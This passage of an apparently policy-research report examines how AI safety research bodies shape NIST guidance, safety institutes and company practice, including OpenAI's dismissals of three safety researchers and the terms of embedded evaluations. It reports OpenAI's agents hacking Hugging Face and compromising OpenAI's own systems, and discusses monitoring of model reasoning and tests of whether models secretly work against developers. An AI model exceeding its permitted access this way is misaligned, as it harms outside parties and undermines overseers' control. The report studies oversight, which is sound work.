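This rebuts the claim that voluntary norms prevent all regulation, but they may still have led to weaker regulation. Without the companies' policies, legislators might have passed stricter rules or failed to agree on any, and there is no comparable industry without such policies to check against. If officials mainly require what companies already do, a norm helps while companies are adding safeguards but does harm when they start removing them. Because the companies have retreated from pausing, legislatures are even less likely to require it.

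Senate Bill 53 may also discourage ambitious promises. It requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep that framework modest. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, which leaves it freer to set or abandon ambitious goals in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

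## Working through safety institutes and technical staff

METR's idea for frontier safety policies reached most companies first through Anthropic and then through the governments behind the Seoul summit. Research bodies also depend on less visible intermediaries, namely the safety institutes and the companies' own engineers and researchers.

### How research bodies reach the institutes

Anyone can comment on draft official guidance. METR lists five responses to US government consultations between June 2023 and March 2025, on subjects from AI accountability to the White House's AI action plan. Apollo Research limited its submission to NIST, the US standards agency, to how to evaluate powerful models, the subject it knew best. These comments are usually public, so outsiders can compare them with the guidance that follows, which they can rarely do with private briefings.

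Institutes also use contracts and grants to pay for tests or studies they lack the staff to do themselves. The British taskforce that became the UK institute was working with ARC Evals, now METR, as early as 2023.

Researchers also bring ideas with them when they join safety institutes. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Such a move can create a conflict of interest, but it also lets a researcher shape a document before outsiders have a draft to comment on.

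### What METR asked for and what NIST wrote

In July 2024 the US institute, part of NIST, published NIST AI 800-1, a voluntary draft guide for companies on preventing the misuse of their models, for example to make chemical weapons or attack computer networks. METR replied in September and asked for fuller guidance on capability elicitation (drawing out everything a model can do) and on robust safeguards.

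The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers both how to measure models' abilities and the weakness of safeguards. One of its seven objectives is to measure misuse risk. A five-page appendix describes what makes a good measurement task, and another appendix gives examples of ways to reduce the risk. NIST also warns that safeguards are "often underdeveloped and brittle", because a model trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply if an attacker rewords it.

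NIST knew about at least one of the problems before METR wrote, so this apparent success may not be entirely METR's doing. Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software trade association, praised the first draft for acknowledging that methods of evaluating safeguards were immature. METR's thinking may also have influenced the first draft through Christiano, who had joined the institute three months before it appeared, and comparing the two drafts would not reveal that influence.

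Other commenters wanted overlapping changes. In a letter to NIST, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, asked for plainer wording about how undeveloped testing methods are (MIRI, 2024). RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) called for more specific advice on threat profiles, risk thresholds and rewards for people who report flaws. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which Schuett, Williams and colleagues wrote for GovAI, asked for more on safety cases and the monitoring of AI agents. If NIST strengthened a passage on testing, any of several letters could have prompted it.

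An agency can also accept a concern without accepting the proposed remedy. In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the think tank IAPS recommended rearranging the draft's seven objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. NIST's second draft, released in January 2025, still had seven objectives but included a diagram showing where each one falls in that life cycle.

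The easiest change to trace is in who the guidance is for. Abbate and Lekas wanted it to cover the whole chain of firms involved in an AI product. The second draft describes what eight groups can do about misuse, including cloud providers, app stores, outside evaluators and the public. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) confirms that NIST had expanded this part, so on this point the text moved in the direction a commenter had asked for. That commenter was a trade association, and safety researchers have no special advantage in a process open to everyone.

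Several organisations linked the revision to their own letters. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta helped found, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy says only that several changes "aligned with" its earlier feedback. Both statements may be true, and METR could make a similar one. NIST could show which comments mattered by publishing its decision on each request and the reason for it, much as OpenAI explained its refusals to METR after the gpt-oss review.

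METR meanwhile tried to give the voluntary guide, NIST AI 800-1, more force. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that controls exports, had proposed requiring developers of advanced models to report to the government. In October, METR (2024) recommended that these reporting requirements refer to the guide. A binding rule that referred to it would have given companies a reason to follow it.

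The plan depended on political support that soon disappeared. Both the guide and the proposed rule drew on an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST released the guide's second draft.

### How institutes reach companies

Institutes can influence a release most directly by testing the model first. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It and the UK institute then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Institutes can also draw on government experts who know things about weapons that nonprofits aren't allowed to know. NIST notes that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded, and that some companies can't get the expertise to assess these dangers.

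Published guidance works more slowly, and some of it is now written for research bodies. An international network of institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 with industry leaders and civil society groups. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Around the time of the meeting, the network completed its first guidance on best practice, written for third-party evaluators.

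UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains how to choose a benchmark that fits the purpose of a test, and how to keep results comparable when testers use different settings or scoring rules. It also covers what to log, common bugs, and how to improve elicitation in repeated rounds. Elicitation was one of the two subjects METR had raised with NIST almost two years earlier, but any experienced tester would probably have included it, so its inclusion doesn't show that METR influenced the guidance. Still, an evaluator who wants more time or better access to a model can now cite the agreed practice of ten governments' institutes.

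Individual institutes also published advice on questions the guidance had left open. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible about their purpose and methods, but withhold details such as test questions about biological weapons or working ways to defeat a safeguard. The French institute advised evaluators with little time or money to start by asking who will use the result and which findings would change what that person does next. A research body that wants to influence companies could use the same questions to decide which studies to run.

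### Voluntary access and changing missions

An institute that depends on voluntary access shares some of METR's weaknesses, since a company can withhold a model or disregard the findings. NIST let companies meet its guide's objectives in whatever way "they deem appropriate", so a company that says it follows the guide may have done very little. An institute adds expertise and official standing to a research body's advice, but usually can't enforce it.

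Governments can also change what an institute is for. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which was to focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a mission that included protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. The institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

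Much of the technical work continued. In early 2026 the renamed US centre asked for comments on another draft, NIST AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says was also for voluntary adoption. The new draft is about running automated benchmarks well. That is a narrower subject than the misuse guide's, which covered a company's whole process, including what to do before deploying a risky model and how to respond to misuse afterwards. Research bodies can still help the US centre measure models better, but better measurements don't determine when a company should hold a model back.

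### What reaches engineers and researchers

Engineers decide many details of a test, such as which tools a model gets and how many attempts it has. A research body can influence these decisions by making a good method easy to use.

When a research body writes a test for Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, a company can run it on an unreleased model without rebuilding the test or giving outsiders access. Each test consists of a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model attempts them (the prompts, tools and number of tries), and a "scorer" that grades the result. An engineer can substitute a stronger solver, keep the tasks and scoring the same, and see how much ability the first solver missed. Institutes also influence the methods of research bodies. METR, for example, had developed its own platform, Vivaria, but later moved to Inspect.

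Software like this makes good practice easier but doesn't require it. A company can run a weak test in Inspect, or run a strong one and ignore the result, so even exact download figures would be poor evidence of influence. Benchmarks can also backfire when researchers publish a score as a warning and engineers who want a more capable model adopt it as a target.

Workshops let researchers discuss problems that benchmark scores rarely show. On 6 July 2026, FAR.AI brought together nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations in Seoul. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of the event, describes several weaknesses in current tests. Some evaluations use only a fraction of the computing power that a model has in real use, which could make it look less capable than it is. An engineer who attended can check for this problem at work the next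 day. On some benchmarks, models have surpassed the experts who grade them.

Staff can also put pressure on management. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown so that safety work could catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, then called METR's report on the attack "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", and days later he resigned with a public warning about AI. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed slowing frontier research.

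Coxon's account is good evidence that the report affected him, since he knows why he resigned. The report's effect on the executives is much less certain. They had also seen the attack, the staff letter and politicians' interest. Endorsing a slower pace is also not yet a change in practice.

### From an outside draft to an OpenAI Slack channel

The best-documented example of an idea passing through staff is the proposal that companies preserve their ability to read a model's visible reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Tomek Korbak, then at the UK institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo Research, led a 2025 paper arguing for this. Their co-authors included leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Korbak and Balesni both later joined OpenAI.

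In the summer of 2026, employees at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Balesni posted a link to the draft in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that by August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

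Within weeks, Greenblatt's draft had reached people who could act on it, without a formal briefing. It probably didn't change Balesni's mind, since he had argued for visible reasoning a year before, but it gave him a text to circulate. In October, OpenAI's research leaders agreed publicly that keeping models open to monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. They did not say OpenAI would give up the designs that Greenblatt and Balesni wanted companies to avoid.

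Up to this point, OpenAI's staff had only received outside research, and reading Greenblatt's draft put none of the company's secrets at risk. Balesni then sent Greenblatt a proposal of his own. He says he had OpenAI's authorisation to discuss it with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first. An employee who does this becomes a source of information for outsiders, and the company has a legitimate interest in what its staff disclose.

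Research bodies need company staff to give them information as well as to read their work. METR's investigators needed someone at OpenAI to explain the records of the Hugging Face attack, and its reviewers at Anthropic wanted to interview staff to check the company's account. But an employee who trusts an outside researcher enough to pass on the researcher's ideas may also talk to him about unreleased models, and the company can't easily tell the two kinds of conversation apart.

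### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security team questioned several employees and asked three of them, the safety researchers Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

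Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

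Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed that access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once. She still thought the three dismissals would teach her former colleagues that working closely with outside safety groups was dangerous.

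OpenAI rejects this account. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described, and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It later added that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. In Wang's case, it said the access itself was not the problem.

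The two sides agree that communication with outsiders played some part, but they disagree about whether anyone passed on confidential information, and outsiders can't settle that. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no public details of the violations. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", but they also erased some of the evidence that might have cleared him. A channel that keeps records would better protect employees who are authorised to speak to investigators.

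In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI's employees may reasonably wonder what kind of contact with outsiders it allows, though two disputed cases don't prove that it punishes such contact.

The three had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. On 22 October, OpenAI announced its three-week pilot with METR and Redwood and promised more partnerships with outside assessors. The announcement is evidence against a complete break, but weaker evidence about the effect of the dismissals, because OpenAI may have arranged the pilot before them. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals and has since hired Greenblatt.

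Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. This account is second-hand and comes from someone in a dispute with the company, but dismissals can make staff more cautious even if OpenAI had good grounds for all of them. An evaluator might then receive every document it asked for and still not hear from the engineer who knows which ones are misleading.

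Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic partly did this in October, when it gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's and told its own employees to share information with them, except for certain categories it considered too likely to leak. These include model architectures, so Anthropic's employees may not tell METR about the kind of design change that Greenblatt and Balesni were trying to prevent.

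## Access to companies and control over what is published

Companies set many terms that limit what an outside evaluator can learn, such as Anthropic's rule that its staff may not discuss model architecture with METR. Other terms limit what the evaluator can tell the public. The two kinds of limit can differ in strictness, so an evaluator may see nearly everything and still publish very little.

### What a company can open

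Access is what a company lets an outsider see or use, for a given time and on given conditions. Companies most often give access only to the model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most third-party evaluators have worked through an API, a remote connection for sending the model requests and reading its answers. Evaluators can use an API to measure what the model can do, but they can't see how the company uses or supervises it.

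A company can also give outside researchers access to a model's internal reasoning, the unedited text it writes while working on a task. The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report did this for their most capable internal models. Companies guard this text closely because it may reveal how they trained the model.

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, divide the rest into infrastructure, documents and staff. Infrastructure includes monitoring systems and training environments, which an evaluator needs to find out how a behaviour arose or whether an alarm works. Documents include test results, agent logs and incident reports. If the company allows it, staff can explain what the documents leave out.

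The length of access matters as much as any of these. An evaluator with two days has to accept the data the company has prepared, while one with several months can notice a gap, ask for more data and check it. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access because AI systems change quickly. They propose giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. A company that refuses a request should give the evaluator a specific reason.

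*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that discussions of access often overlook evaluators' own privacy and security. For example, a company that could read an evaluator's test questions in advance could train its model to pass.

### Redaction, approval and editorial control

A company may hold three different powers over an evaluator's report. Redaction lets it remove specified confidential information. Approval lets it block publication until it agrees. Editorial control lets it decide what the report says, including its conclusions and emphasis.

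Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring software missed 40 of 100 simulated attacks because of a bug. With a right of redaction, the company could remove the description of the bug. With a right of approval, it could block the whole report. With editorial control, it could replace "missed 40" with "caught most".

In practice, these powers overlap. If a company can redact anything non-public from a report about its internal systems, it can remove most of the report. If it has a right of approval, it can ask for softer wording and withhold consent until the wording changes. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. This restriction is meant to protect secrets, but it also lets the company block any finding that the evaluator can't explain without confidential evidence.

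Redaction does less damage when the evaluator can tell readers about it. METR's four-company report opened with a statement that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from redactions noted in the text. METR (2025) had earlier read the draft of Anthropic's own sabotage report with and without the company's redactions, and found them justified on balance. Readers have to trust METR in both cases, but they know that somebody outside the company has seen the missing text.

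METR and Redwood accepted much weaker terms for their pilot test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Their researchers could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers' OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

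### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

While that pilot was under way, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate how its agents had come to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the terms in outline. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an agreement of 29 July for two days on site and seven questions about which models were involved, what instructions they had received, what they did and how they reasoned.

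Six of the questions resembled ones METR had proposed in a post about investigating such incidents. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the benchmark the agents were attempting had contributed to their behaviour. The question was reasonable, though the answer could shift some blame to the benchmark's developers.

Under the agreement, OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although related incidents in training had begun in May and agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned fixes. METR's post had suggested asking how such behaviour arises in training and whether it belongs to a wider pattern, but both questions were out of scope.

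OpenAI covered the earlier and later events in its own 37-page report, published the same day. The report omitted the specific prompt OpenAI had given the agents, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The outside investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so the public has only the company's account of much of the incident.

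The investigators' two days at OpenAI became six, over three visits. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and they returned on 15 and 16 August. Until then they had worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then gave them 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the same message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they received slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity on that board.

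OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the extra visits, which improved the investigation considerably. But the investigators had no right to return, and a less cooperative company could have limited them to the first 285 transcripts.

The investigators also had to request data from OpenAI because they couldn't search its systems themselves. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Because they had a lot of data and little time, they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and they warn that these agents made errors and showed poor judgement. They took no payment but used free API credits worth roughly $400,000.

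OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the outline of the terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. They included marked paraphrases of others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state at the top of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

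That statement covers only what OpenAI removed. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had formal editorial control, and any author might accept good advice about clarity. But the investigators admit in a footnote that they were "consciously aware that we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stand by their conclusions.

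The admission was unusually candid, which makes their other assurances easier to believe. But readers cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher without that worry, because only the earlier drafts could show this and they are not public.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the short initial visit and the reliance on AI agents, and called the result "not exactly a complete study". (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Some critics refused to call the report independent because, in their view, OpenAI chose the dates, approved the questions and could redact the text, and then took credit for openness. One suggested remedy was a law that sends in investigators after a serious incident, as happens after a plane crash.

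The critics' complaint about scope is stronger than the one about redaction. The investigators put their reputations behind the claim that nothing else important was removed, and several OpenAI employees would know if it was false. But they couldn't have reported on safeguards they had agreed not to examine, even with complete freedom to publish.

### Pledges, conditions and negotiations

Charnock and colleagues date the first assessment by an embedded evaluator to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators even if no rival did the same. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-level access. According to Reuters, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without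 editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

OpenAI soon published more detailed principles, under which a company and its assessors would agree on scope and access before testing. The assessors would control their findings, and the company would protect sensitive information. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before publication. A limited delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a company's safety argument is weak, because publishing that finding creates no new danger.

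Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter the same month. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they also want to exclude evaluators that do other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Accenture, is already a commercial partner.

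The demand for protection from retaliation addresses a gap in the companies' pledges. A company that gives up editorial control can still punish an unwelcome report by ending the evaluator's access.

Private negotiations lagged behind the public promises. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its two anonymous sources said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

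Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice allowed evaluators to disclose whether it had made major redactions. Its monitoring pilot that summer had not followed this practice.

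### The companies' case for secrecy

According to Reuters, the companies told evaluators that they were worried about leaks to rivals. The worry is reasonable because METR works with several competing companies, and an evaluator who has learned how one of them trains its models will still know it when visiting the next. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people working on site may come across sensitive information by accident.

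Evaluators are also attractive targets for thieves, because a small nonprofit can hold secrets from several AI companies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access to public models, and had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident.

Secrecy can also serve safety. If Anthropic has found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing the details could help every other developer speed up too. People who don't care about Anthropic's profits might still want it to keep the method secret. This argument could be right even though it is convenient for a company heading for a stock market listing.

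Reuters describes two precautions under discussion. Company employees would observe embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues suggest others, such as keeping evaluators away from unrelated operations, limiting what they can take off site, and requiring a waiting period before they move to a rival.

Some of these precautions would make evaluations worse. An engineer may be less frank when a colleague is listening. Qualified evaluators are also so scarce that tying each one to a single company would leave some companies without any. Working on site has a security advantage, though, because the most sensitive material never has to leave the building. This gives a company that fears leaks some reason to prefer embedded evaluators to remote ones.

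A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. Even an evaluator that keeps this information perfectly secure may be unable to explain its conclusions to the public without revealing it.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six evaluators received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's employees may not share model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information with them.

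Clubic explains that evaluators aren't given details of the architecture because they may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details after an internal review if an assessment really needs them. The six evaluators are bound by confidentiality agreements, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. This is a clear improvement for METR, but Anthropic still had a veto over the METR review that appeared five days later, outside this arrangement.

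The day before the announcement, METR had proposed its own terms for such work. These included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia. Anthropic's terms come closest to METR's on openness, since Anthropic has published the main categories of information it withholds and METR can complain about redactions.

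Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is building a system with three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may criticise | None |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

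New partners start with less access and freedom so that Anthropic can check whether they are competent and can keep secrets. This is sensible when a company knows little about an evaluator, but it also lets Anthropic see how critical the evaluator is before deciding whether to give up its veto, and a new evaluator will know that.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because outsiders know too little about the risks. It admits the comparison is imperfect. Banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement.

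The terms had their first serious test on 5 November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. An evaluator that needed Anthropic's approval to publish might not have been able to do so.

METR had much less freedom to discuss the evidence. Anthropic made extensive redactions, which it said were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and to say whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

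Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from speeding up further. This is a serious loss, because anyone predicting the next year would want to examine these obstacles. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would have been especially useful.

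### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. The resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models.

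Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares the four agreements, which differ widely:

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; six evaluators |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
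| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has published the most detail. It will write two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, or for security or intellectual property reasons. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because it might look bad.

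The rules for interviews are stricter. Apollo can publish an employee's claim, such as that a monitoring system was switched off for a month, only if OpenAI formally confirms it (called attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistakes and rumours, but it also gives the company some control over whether its own staff's testimony is published.

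OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, and OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people. According to NPR, if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem discreetly is unlikely to approach them on those terms, especially so soon after the October dismissals.

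Researchers quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Amodei had considered such checks a central reason to have embedded evaluators.

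Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, says that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating, since Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer. Balesni is in a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his main point, because assessors who work for a few weeks or months, with selected staff and no Slack, do not have an employee's access.

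In its defence, OpenAI says that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It plans a second assessment with Transluce in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. Mowshowitz also welcomed OpenAI's decision to choose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to.

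The publication terms have improved in one respect. Apollo can tell readers how OpenAI's redactions affect its findings, which METR and Redwood couldn't do after their monitoring pilot. Apollo can also disclose when OpenAI declines an attestation, so its two reports should give outsiders some idea of how often OpenAI does so.

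## Independence in money, careers and ideas

An evaluator with a contractual right to publish bad news about a company may still hesitate to use it if the company pays the evaluator's fees, or if the evaluator's staff hope to work there. Such a tie is a conflict of interest because it gives the evaluator a reason to prefer one finding to another. The tie alone doesn't show that the evaluator acted on that reason.

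### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have dealt with the problem of independence for decades, and they distinguish two kinds. An auditor is independent in fact if the client's wishes don't affect the auditor's judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all the relevant circumstances would trust that judgement. American securities rules require both, so even an honest accountant can't audit a company whose shares she owns.

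An evaluator can be independent in fact without appearing independent, and vice versa. Suppose a researcher who owns shares in an AI company writes a harsh and accurate report on it. She was independent in fact, but readers who learn about the shares have good reason to doubt her next report, especially if it is favourable.

Influence is harder to spot when no money is involved. METR and Redwood took no payment for their Hugging Face investigation, but the investigators admitted that concern about future invitations had affected their drafting. They would have looked more independent if they had not disclosed this.

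Independence in fact is a state of mind, so outsiders have to infer it from what they can see, which is often limited. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) compared twelve evaluation projects but had to rely on "observable indicators" of independence because the contract terms were not public.

### Who pays for the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations* provides the broadest evidence on money. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, identifies who carried out each one, and traces that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it maps, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per card.

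The same outside evaluators appear in several companies' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Because any small field will show some concentration by chance, researchers compared the actual funding with a chance allocation and found it was significantly more concentrated.

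An advantage of having few evaluators is that the same team can test several companies' models and compare them. But if that team overlooks a danger, or its main donor loses interest, several companies lose a check at once.

The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Companies write the system cards, so they could leave out a test that embarrassed them. A simple count gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a two-month review. System cards accompany new models, so the map probably misses other kinds of outside work, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The map can show who had a motive to please a company, but not whether that motive changed anyone's findings.

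### METR's rule against company money

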